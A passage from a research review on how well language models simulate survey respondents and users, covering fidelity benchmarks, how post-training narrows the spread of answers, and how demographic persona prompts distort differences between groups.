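By contrast, Robbani (2026), *Readable, Faithful, Used*, states flatly that general capability does not predict simulation fidelity. Robbani's own experiments mostly examine the internals of one 7-billion-parameter model, so they can't settle the question. Robbani supports the claim by citing Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, who write only that higher capability does not *necessarily* yield more faithful simulation.

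Zhou and colleagues studied simulated customers, which developers use to test customer-service chatbots, rather than simulated survey respondents. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, and then had 31 models play the same customers with the same chatbot. Their score averages six components, each scored up to 100. Four describe how the customers talk: their style, how much information they give and when, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. The other two compare human and simulated customers on how often the chatbot succeeds and how they rate it afterwards.

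DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest among the models at 76.0, compared with 92.7 when one group of people was compared with another. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 69.5, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0. The score rose reliably with the Chatbot Arena rating only within the GPT family.

The gap comes mostly from how the model writes. Asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences and added that it couldn't remember the order number. Politeness markers appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Post-training rewards models for being courteous and complete, and more capable assistants may be better at both.

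### An audit of whole questionnaires

The second awkward result does concern a survey. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about organisational change, engagement at work and their own performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, each with 11 details such as age, role and sector, and had every model fill in the whole questionnaire in Lithuanian as each employee. The paper's score runs from 0 to 1 and combines five components.

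- Distribution (25%) is how closely the answers to each question match the human response distribution.
- Correlation (25%) is whether answers to pairs of questions go together as they do among people.
- Reliability (20%) is whether the questions about attitudes to change hang together about as well as they do for people.
- Mediation (20%) concerns a pattern in the human data, where people with better attitudes to change perform better partly because they are more engaged. The component compares the size of this indirect effect, 0.16 in the human data, with the simulated one.
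- Group differences (10%) covers 96 comparisons, such as managers against other staff.

| Source of the answers | Distribution | Correlation | Reliability | Mediation | Group differences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people's real answers | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
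| MiniMax M3 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The copula is the same kind of statistical model that beat every language model in Kumagae and Kaneko's test. Here it matched the best of the 37 language models without using data from the 100 people whose answers it simulated. But it needed 163 other people's answers to the same questions, which the language models weren't given. Like the language models, it scored worse than the real answers.

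The models' ranking looks unrelated to their general strength. MiniMax M3 came first, followed by MiniMax M2.7 (0.81) and Kimi K2.7 Code (0.80), all open-weight models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, came fifth. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.74, well above the larger GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5 (both 0.61). Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last.

I don't think this ranking carries much weight, though, because it depends heavily on one component, mediation. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored zero on it. Their simulated employees showed the right pattern, but four to seven times too strongly, and the formula gives zero to any error above 0.5. Removing mediation and rescaling the rest to run from 0 to 1 nearly closes the gap between the first and last models, but widens the gap between the models and real people. MiniMax M3 then scores 0.77, GPT-5.4 0.76, Claude Opus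 4.7 0.75 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the copula and 0.93 for the real people.

Estimates of mediation from 100 people are also noisy. MiniMax M3 scored higher on mediation than the real answers of the people it simulated. The ranking changes with the prompt too. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė wrote the profile as a paragraph instead of a list and left out two details, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.51.

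All these scores come from models on their lowest reasoning setting. When the team reran six models with high reasoning effort, three scored higher and three scored lower. Claude Opus 4.7 still ranked first among the six and GPT-5.4 last, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 0.75 to 0.65. These results are more mixed than SimBench's, but they give no reason to use more reasoning.

The finding that no model convincingly simulated a set of individual people still holds. A simple program trained to tell simulated questionnaires from real ones did so almost perfectly for every model, including the top-ranked ones. When the researchers averaged the answers of all the models, the result scored only 0.56, lower than any single model, because averaging removed most of the differences between people.

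### Why the studies disagree

The task explains most of the disagreement. On SimBench, a post-trained model reads a question and states what percentage of a group would pick each option. This is close to a test of knowledge, so it isn't surprising that scores correlate with MMLU-Pro scores. Acting out one customer or one employee at a time requires answers as terse, inconsistent and varied as people's, and these qualities don't raise scores on general tests.

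Even in ordinary surveys, which model does better can depend on the measure. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo with two Llama 3 models of 8 billion parameters. The GPT models picked respondents' multiple-choice answers correctly more often (46.8% against 43.0%), but the much smaller Llama models were level or slightly ahead at matching the distribution of numerical answers (0.526 against 0.519, where higher is better). On the American National Election Study, GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on multiple-choice questions by 84% to 79% but did slightly worse on numerical ones. Similarly, in *OdysSim* (2026), which covers simulated conversation and behaviour, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters in the Qwen3 Instruct family improved one of two overall measures and left the other unchanged.

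The measure of capability probably plays a smaller part. Zhou and colleagues used the Chatbot Arena rating, which was also one of the weaker predictors on SimBench, at 0.71. The range of models seems to explain little. Their models ranged from one with 7 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so capability varied enough for a trend to show up.

### Frontier models in late 2026

If this account is right, the newest models should still do better when they estimate percentages for a population. SimBench can't test this because its models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 961 questions from seven survey programmes.

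They express fidelity as an effective sample size. A model is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people:

*r* = *V* / *G*.

*G* is the model's mean squared error, summed over the answer options. *V* is the variance of a single person's answer, which is 0.48 for a question that splits 60/40. On such a question, a model worth 6 respondents would typically be off by about 20 percentage points, one worth 23 by about 10, and one worth 100 by about 5.

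| Model or simple guess | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 4 |
| Five open-weight models (7 to 27 billion parameters) | 6–8 |
| Average human answer to other questions with the same options | 8 |
| Another population's answer to the same question | 10 |
| Mid-tier GPT and Claude models | 10–12 |
| Upper-tier GPT and Claude models | 14–20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 |

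Scores rose with each step up in model size or tier, which supports the view that capability helps with this task. Models have probably also improved since SimBench. An even split is as accurate as a sample of 4 respondents, so a model as accurate as a sample of 23 has a typical error about √(4/23), or 42%, of an even split's. On SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was 59% of an even split's. The comparison is loose because the two studies measure distance differently and SimBench includes questions about gambles and jokes, on which models do worst.

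Some of the high scores on old surveys come from models recalling published results. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but between 13 and 79 on the other six programmes. A score that high suggests that the model had seen the published percentages. To avoid this, Bang and colleagues added 250 poll questions from October and early November 2026, after every model had finished training. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these, and their ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98). The scores were higher than on the old surveys mainly because the new polls came largely from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better. On the Afrobarometer, its Latin American counterpart and the multi-country collection GlobalOpinionQA, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

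The average also obscures some very large errors. Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than a sample of 23 respondents on three out of four questions, but the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error. Asking a second strong model doesn't help find these errors, because when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. All sixteen models combined were only as accurate as a sample of 25 respondents.

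## What post-training does to the spread of answers

The sixteen highest scores on SimBench all belong to post-trained models. The best base model, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, scored 15.90, compared with 40.80 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But post-training also narrows the range of answers a model gives, which is a problem for the many surveys meant to measure how opinion is divided. How much the narrowing matters depends on how divided people are and how the researcher gets answers from the model.

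### Covering every answer or settling on one

If half of the posts about a policy in a base model's training text support it and half oppose it, the model makes a very large error on the opposing posts when it gives opposition almost no probability. Training therefore pushes the model to keep some probability on every view in the text.

This training minimises a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If *p* is the distribution in the text and *q* is the model's, the divergence is

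KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ), summed over all options *k*.

Each option counts in proportion to *p*, so nearly ruling out a common answer is very costly. Swapping the two distributions gives a different number:

KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*ₖ log(*q*ₖ / *p*ₖ).

Here each option counts in proportion to *q*, so the penalty is small for leaving out an answer that many people give and large for giving answers that almost nobody gives.

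Suppose 47% of people choose one end of a five-point scale, 47% choose the other end, and 2% choose each of the three points between. A model that spreads its answers evenly across the scale doesn't match them, and neither does a model that gives nearly all its answers at one end.

| Model | KL(*p*‖*q*) | KL(*q*‖*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every point | 0.66 | 1.04 |
| 92% on one end, 2% on every other point | 1.17 | 0.55 |

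A lower KL divergence is better. KL(*p*‖*q*) is lower for the even model, while KL(*q*‖*p*) is lower for the one that leaves out almost half the population. A model that matched people exactly would score zero on both, so the choice of measure matters only when the match is imperfect.

Hu and colleagues use this contrast to explain post-training. Predicting text minimises KL(*p*‖*q*), while training by reward minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the model to a target distribution that favours high-reward answers. This direction is more practical because averaging over *q* only requires samples from the model. Averaging over the target would require sampling from it, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes as intractable.

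### Why the target is already narrow

This contrast is only part of the explanation, because the training target often has little spread. In the usual form of reward training, human raters compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices as a numerical reward, and training raises the language model's expected reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model trained only to maximize expected reward does best by always giving the highest-reward reply, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

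*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% prefer another. The replies' rewards differ by only 0.04, but a model trained on reward alone would end up giving the first reply every time.

Developers limit this by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reward training. The objective becomes

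expected reward − *β* · KL(*π*‖*π*ᵣₑ𝒻),

where *π* is the trained model, *π*ᵣₑ𝒻 is the reference model and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution gives each reply *y* a probability proportional to

*π*ᵣₑ𝒻(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*),

where *r*(*y*) is its reward. If the reference model gives both replies equal probability, *β* = 1 reproduces the raters' 51/49 split. With *β* = 0.1 the split becomes 60/40, and with *β* = 0.01 it becomes 98/2. A strong penalty has its own problem, since it preserves the reference model's bias. With *β* = 1 and a reference model that starts at 70/30, the result is 71/29.

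A narrow distribution of answers is often the optimal solution to the post-training objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show this mathematically and in experiments in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They also find that reversing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't restore the variety on its own. The raters are also judging an assistant's replies rather than answering a survey, so the opinion that training favours may be the one that makes the better-sounding reply.

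Supervised fine-tuning, like reward, can narrow the spread of answers. Most post-training starts with this step, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. It minimises KL(*p*‖*q*), just as predicting text does, so the model learns to cover all the examples. But if the examples vary little, the model's answers will too.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training and measured how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks. The version trained to reason lost 62% of the base model's variety when it was trained to imitate replies from only two other models. The version trained on broader examples lost 38% at the same stage, and another 23 percentage points when it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The two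 versions ended with 38% and 34% of the original variety, respectively.

Models that went straight from the base model to reward training kept 93% of the variety in their answers. Those rewards were largely for work such as maths, code and following instructions, so the result doesn't show whether rewards based on human taste would also preserve variety. The test tasks were also mostly summaries, code and stories. On prompts about contested values, though, the reasoning version lost 78% of its variety, more than its average loss. Switching off its written reasoning didn't bring the variety back, which suggests that the narrowing is in the model's parameters and not in the format of its replies.

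### Where post-training helps and where it hurts

A model whose answers vary little can still match people closely when most people agree. Suppose one model always answers "yes" and another answers "yes" 70% of the time on every question. If 95% of people say yes, the first model's total variation distance (TVD) from the human answers is 0.05 and the second's is 0.25. If people split evenly, the distances are 0.50 and 0.20.

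Hu and colleagues found this pattern when they compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. They measured disagreement among people by normalised entropy, which is

−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *K*

for a question with *K* options. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly. Post-training added up to 40 points to the SimBench score on questions where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement rose (*r* = −0.94) and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8. On a yes/no question, that is a split of about 76/24, so the divided questions include many on which one side has a comfortable majority.

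The correlation appears to describe averages over groups of questions with similar entropy, and single questions vary much more. In a regression on 207,837 individual results, dataset, model and entropy together explained only 17% of the variation in TVD. Even so, for each rise of 0.1 in entropy, TVD fell by about 0.025 for base models and rose by about 0.010 for post-trained ones.

On questions that divide people, even uniform guessing comes close to how people's answers are spread. Some of base models' advantage on these questions therefore comes from keeping probability on every answer, which doesn't require knowing how many people give each one.

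Hu and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to split the average effect of post-training into two parts. The first is the effect through the entropy of the model's predictions. Post-training lowered entropy by 0.11 on average, and each unit of entropy added 15.60 points, so this part is a loss of 1.74 points, allowing for rounding. The second is the effect with entropy held fixed, a gain of 6.46 points. The total effect is a gain of 4.72 points.

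The researchers attribute the 6.46 points mainly to better following of instructions and personas. That is plausible, but the analysis doesn't measure instruction-following. The figure also includes the effects of every other difference between the two groups of models, including how the researchers read out the answers.

### How much the read-out method explains

The comparison used token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for post-trained ones, so it does not separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the method. Hu and colleagues checked this choice by scoring several post-trained models both ways. Token probabilities often gave these models scores far below zero, while base models did reasonably well with that method.

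The check suggests that the choice of method hid some of the damage from post-training. If answers from both base and post-trained models had been read from token probabilities, post-training's average gain of 4.72 points would probably have been a loss. But the check reports only overall scores, so it doesn't show whether the crossing point at 0.8 would move. It also didn't include prompting a base model for percentages.

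*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained models from three families on seven datasets, using the probabilities that each model gave to the valid answers. The post-trained model was further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the exception was a synthetic task about random draws. On international opinion questions, post-training raised the Jensen–Shannon divergence between Gemma 3 12B's answers and the target from 0.094 to 0.270.

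In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of predicting survey answers with language models. They used 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey of Americans, asked about the whole population and about six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. In emulation, a model answered as one participant in its own words, 100 times per question, and another language model matched each reply to a survey option. In estimation, the model directly estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. Base models did this by completing a partly written distribution.

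| Model | Version | TVD when answering as individuals | TVD when stating percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B | Post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Post-trained | not tested | 0.142 |

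Post-training raised the error of individual answers by 0.12 to 0.20 in all three pairs. It lowered the error of stated percentages by 0.02 and 0.04 in two pairs and raised it slightly in the smallest. Whether post-training appears to help or hurt therefore depends largely on which of the two is measured. In these pairs, it widened the knowledge-to-simulation gap, the difference between how well a model describes a distribution and how well it samples from it. For comparison, an even split would have an error of 0.271.

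The base models' win is modest, since they beat an even split on TVD in only 11 of 21 cases. They beat it in 20 of 21 on the Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for landing near the right option. The test is also somewhat noisy, since the matching model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample of replies, and between 13% and 21% of the base models' replies were unusable.

Even when the temperature was raised to 1.5, the post-trained models' replies to a question shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs with one another as the base models' replies did.

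When a model's answers vary too little within each group, it can also exaggerate the differences between groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes, a model that always gives each group's majority answer turns a gap of 20 points into one of 100. In this test, post-trained models produced differences between groups about twice as large as the real ones, while base models produced differences about 70% of the real size. Base models also ranked the gaps more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models.

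The spread of answers from a single post-trained model also depends on how the answers are collected. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, gave commercial models up to 500 personas and questions that allow several answers. When each persona had to commit to its answers, there were 66 of 128 combinations of model and option in which no persona chose the option. With two of the five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents had. When the same personas stated a probability for each option, every option received some share of the answers. Any probability above zero ensures that, but the average error also fell by 4.5 to 7.3 points on the questions without a limit on the number of answers.

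Asking models for percentages can also fail. One German question let people name at most two important issues, and two of the three models did worse when asked for percentages. Their percentages added up to 620 and 760, while the real answers added up to 192. After the percentages were rescaled to fit the limit, both models did better with them than without them, so a researcher who asks for percentages should check that they are consistent with the rules of the question.

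### Training that keeps the spread

Several groups have tried to change post-training. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty for leaving the reference model with a bonus for varied answers. When the bonus has the right strength, the optimal model gives each reply the share that raters' preferences imply, so a 51/49 split in preferences stays 51/49 in the replies. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this cut the divergence between the model and those preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer, so the reward falls as the model gives that answer more often.

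GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, so that all good answers become equally likely. This suits drug design or mathematics, where any valid solution will do, but not a survey, where a view that 20% of people hold should appear in 20% of answers.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, train a base model to write a short label, with features such as topic and setting, before each text. Post-training then improves the text that follows a label without changing how the model chooses labels, so the model still picks from the full range. The loss of variety was up to six times smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning. The tests used stories and chat prompts, so nobody yet knows whether the method gets the proportions of opinion right.

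The training method of Sorensen and colleagues comes closest to what surveys need. They trained models on more than 40 sources in which many answers are valid, including the differing answers of real people, and tested them on datasets left out of training. Compared with the base models, the fit to the target distribution improved in 10 of 21 cases, stayed level in 10 and worsened in one. The trained models also put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for the base models. Centaur, a Llama model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, likewise kept the base models' strength on divided questions in SimBench.

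### When a stronger assistant is a worse stand-in

A larger post-trained model can be better at stating the spread of answers as percentages but worse at reproducing it when answering as individuals. In the Grief-Albert test, the post-trained Olmo with 32 billion parameters had a lower error than the 7-billion version when it stated percentages (0.185 versus 0.285), but a higher error when it answered as individuals (0.427 versus 0.372). This comparison covers only two sizes of one model family.

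Springer and colleagues found a similar trend in the variety of stories from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger post-trained models mostly wrote less varied ones. Asking for several different stories at once helped but didn't close the gap. They attribute the trend in post-trained models to larger models fitting the post-training examples more closely, including their narrow range. In their own training runs, variety was lower when models fit those examples more closely and when they trained on more of them.

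Another reason, Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest, may be that post-training turns a base model's many voices into a single assistant character, which then plays the described person. But post-training might simply make the outputs less random without creating such a character, and they can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

A stronger assistant is likely to do worse when a study uses it to simulate respondents one at a time on a question that divides people. Twelve simulated jurors who all reason like the same assistant are unlikely to disagree as twelve people would. This matters little where most people agree, since the answer the model favours is then usually the right one. It also matters much less when the researcher wants only the overall shares and asks the model for them as percentages. When asked for percentages in the Pew test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest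 TVD, well below that of every base model.

Studies that need whole questionnaires from separate people can't rely on percentages stated by a model. A base model may suit these studies better, but companies don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so it is unknown whether the trade-off persists in those models.

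## Why demographic descriptions work unevenly

Most persona prompts describe a person by traits such as sex, age, race and party, so fidelity depends on how much each trait affects the answer. Among real people, a single trait often has little effect. Suppose a population has equal numbers of women and men, and 55% of the women and 50% of the men support a policy. Sex then accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in answers, and knowing someone's sex does not make a guess about their view more accurate.

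A simulation can make this 5-point gap too small or too large. If the model answers "yes" for 52.5% of both groups, it flattens the gap to 0. If it answers "yes" for 62.5% of women and 42.5% of men, it exaggerates the gap to 20 points, and sex accounts for about 4% of the variation, 16 times as much as among real people. Both simulations get the overall total of 52.5% right, so comparing totals would not reveal either error.

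### Fidelity for specific groups

In SimBench, Hu and colleagues scored four models twice on the same questions, once on simulating the whole population's answers and once on simulating a single group's. Every model did worse on the groups. DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 1.27 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 3.13, DeepSeek-R1's by 3.79 and GPT-4.1's by 3.94. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 4.61.

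The loss varied more from trait to trait than from model to model.

| Trait that defines the group | Change in SimBench score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.17 |
| Employment | −3.03 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Marital status | −1.80 |
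| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

These losses are probably larger than they would be on an ordinary survey, because Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differ most. The scores also don't show whether naming the group made the answers worse. A model that ignored the group and repeated its national estimate would usually lose points too, since the groups' answers differ from the national ones.

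### Whether the profile helps

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rate how polite workplace emails were, how intimate tweets were and how offensive Reddit comments were, each on a five-point scale. The human ratings came from 971 people of known gender, age, race and education. To isolate the effect of the demographic profile, the researchers compared each model's ratings with each group's ratings, with and without the profile in the prompt. They scored similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

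Without a demographic profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters most closely. Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 post-trained models, it helped five, made five worse and left two unchanged.

The demographic profile had an average effect close to zero on post-trained models because gains for some groups cancelled out losses for others. It brought the ratings closer to those of men, White people and people with a high-school or college education, but moved them away from those of women, Black people, Asian people and people with graduate degrees. The largest losses were in ratings of offensiveness, where describing the rater as Black cut the similarity to Black raters by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction.

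One reason was that the descriptions shifted models' ratings too far. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but describing the rater as Black raised post-trained models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 higher than average, but describing the rater as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. For one group, the description shifted politeness ratings in the wrong direction. Asian raters scored emails 0.027 lower than average, but describing the rater as Asian raised the models' ratings by 0.029.

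Much of the change had little to do with the group in the profile. Profiles of every kind tended to raise politeness ratings, which helped because the models' ratings had started too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people. For offensiveness, the same increase moved post-trained models' ratings away from the human ones. A profile can therefore improve a model's score by correcting a general bias, without making the model any better at simulating the group.

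Each text had only about six human ratings, so a group's distribution for a single text may come from two or three people. The averages over thousands of texts are more reliable. The study covers judgements of short English texts, and its findings may not carry over to opinion surveys.

### Gaps that are too large

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answer survey questions in the role of real respondents, each described by five to seven traits. They used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, with about 100 respondents per question.

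The simplest baseline was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same traits. On the US survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best language model matched it, while a logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the language models were right 17.0% to 24.9% when they gave a single answer. As in Huang and Lee's comparison, only the table and the regression used other people's answers.

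The team then measured how much of the variation in answers a trait explains:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups).

The stereotyping index is the model's η² minus the human η², so it is positive when the trait matters more in the simulation than among people. It was positive for all four models on both surveys. The most extreme example was confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among Americans but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

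The index mixes two errors, though, because η² also rises when answers within each group vary too little. Suppose two equally large groups average 3.0 and 3.4 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2 within each. η² is then about 3%. A model with the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.2 would have an η² of 50%. Since post-training reduces the spread of individual answers, part of the stereotyping index probably comes from that reduction rather than from inaccurate group averages.

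Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps between groups, as differences in the share of each group at the high end of the scale. With single answers, the typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times too large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the US survey and 2.5 times too large on the World Values Survey. On one question, about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, education groups differed by less than 5 points among real people and by 74 points in the simulation. Claude also misidentified the most extreme group half the time on the US survey and 72% of the time on the World Values Survey. A company using such simulations to choose which customers to target would often choose the wrong ones, and simulated jurors and judgements of what is reasonable carry the same risk when they rely on demographic profiles.

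Chance inflates some of these gaps, because the simulated figures come from only about 100 people per question, while the human figures come from the full surveys. But chance can't explain a jump from 1.5% to 67%.

### Gaps that are too small

A later study, *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026), found the opposite error. It simulated 1,000 US respondents to a Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 US respondents to an international survey on national identity. The prompt contained eight of the person's answers to other questions and, in some versions, 15 demographic details. The main tests used eleven open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

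The analysis covered only group differences of at least 5 points that sampling error was unlikely to explain. The typical simulated difference was about a fifth of the real one, and the models missed 55% of the differences altogether. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

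Some simulated differences between groups were the reverse of the real ones. Among real respondents, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven models put atheists ahead. Errors were worst overall for religion and ethnic origin. The models did much better on income. For example, the simulated gap between income groups in owning stocks outside retirement accounts was 51 points, slightly larger than the real gap of 45 points.

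The models did better on people's circumstances than on their attitudes. The typical model reproduced 76% of the group differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in views about government or the causes of inequality. A regression trained on other respondents' answers reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. Income and education predict a person's savings fairly well, so the profile alone provides much of the information needed to estimate them. Attitudes vary much more among people with the same profile.

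The two studies disagree partly because they measured different gaps between groups. Chen and colleagues included traits that barely affect people's answers, where a simulated gap can hardly be smaller than the real one, while Wang, Shan and Ku left those traits out. The studies also got answers from the models in different ways. Taking a single answer per simulated person tends to widen the gaps, and Wang, Shan and Ku avoided this by averaging the probabilities of all the options.

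Both errors can also occur in the same model. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) asked eight models how 1,000 people with a given profile would answer questions from 15 Pew surveys. They measured how far each trait moves a group's answers from the national ones as the percentage of answers that would have to change for the two to match.

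| Trait | Real shift from the national answers | GPT-4o mini's shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Party | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| Race | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Religion | 8.8 | 9.3 |

Gender and party moved the simulated answers nearly twice as far as they should have. Race and religion, the two strongest influences among real people, moved them by about the right distance on average, but errors on individual questions could be large. On a question about job worries, GPT-4o mini gave simulated Hispanic respondents exactly the same answers as everyone else, although real Hispanic respondents differed from the population by 23 points. On a question about paying bills, it moved high earners' answers in the right direction but 2.5 times too far.

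### Matching the total with the wrong profile

Sellers of simulated panels often show that their panel matches published survey results. Doudkin, who has a commercial interest in such panels, tested whether such a match is evidence about the simulated people. When the personas had to commit to their answers, the panels missed the published national percentages by an average of 12.4 points per option. The same models, asked directly for the national percentages without personas, had an average error of 6.3 points and were more accurate than the panels in all nine comparisons. Having each persona state probabilities gave an average error of 5.3 points after rescaling, but was more accurate than asking directly in only four of the nine.

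Doudkin then used the raw data of a US survey to work out how three narrowly defined groups had answered a question about life events, such as getting married or visiting an emergency room. No published table contains these figures. Using the national percentages for every group gave an average error of 7.0 points, compared with 7.5 for the direct question and 7.7 for the better of the two panel methods. Giving the personas traits therefore produced estimates no better than those made by ignoring the groups.

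The result was similar for thirty more groups, where two models' stated probabilities were off by 6.1 and 5.1 points and the national percentages were off by 4.85. The models' answers partly reflected which groups were above or below average on each option. For the typical option, the simulated and real departures from the average correlated at 0.79 for one model and 0.86 for the other, although Doudkin chose groups that differed widely, which raises these figures. The bigger problem was the overall level of the answers, which was typically too high or too low by about 4.5 points across all groups.

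Wang, Shan and Ku tested the same thing by giving each simulated respondent the profile of another, randomly chosen respondent. When the profiles left out the person's earlier answers, the wrong profiles improved the overall totals by 8 to 10 points compared with no profile, about as much as the correct ones. But the correct profiles reproduced 40% of the group differences in the Pew survey, while the wrong ones reproduced about 1%. Checking a simulated panel against national totals would therefore not reveal that its respondents had been given the wrong profiles.

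The swapped profiles also showed that the models mostly answered as a typical member of the labelled group and took little from the person's own earlier answers. When the researchers grouped the answers by the label in the prompt, which belonged to someone else, the models reproduced 36% of the real differences between groups in the Pew survey. When they grouped the same answers by the respondents' actual traits, the models reproduced 12%.

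### Inside one model

A model could miss group differences because it lacks the information or because it doesn't use the information it has. Earlier research showed that a group's opinions can be read from a model's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. Robbani looked for both kinds of failure in the base model Mistral-7B.

Robbani first mapped how real groups differ. The study took 169 groups defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, and measured how far apart each pair of groups was in its answers to up to 300 Pew questions. Robbani then gave Mistral-7B a short description of each group and recorded the model's activations at 1,089 places, mostly attention heads, which are components that each pick out particular information from earlier in the text. At each place, the distances between the groups' activations formed a second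 map.

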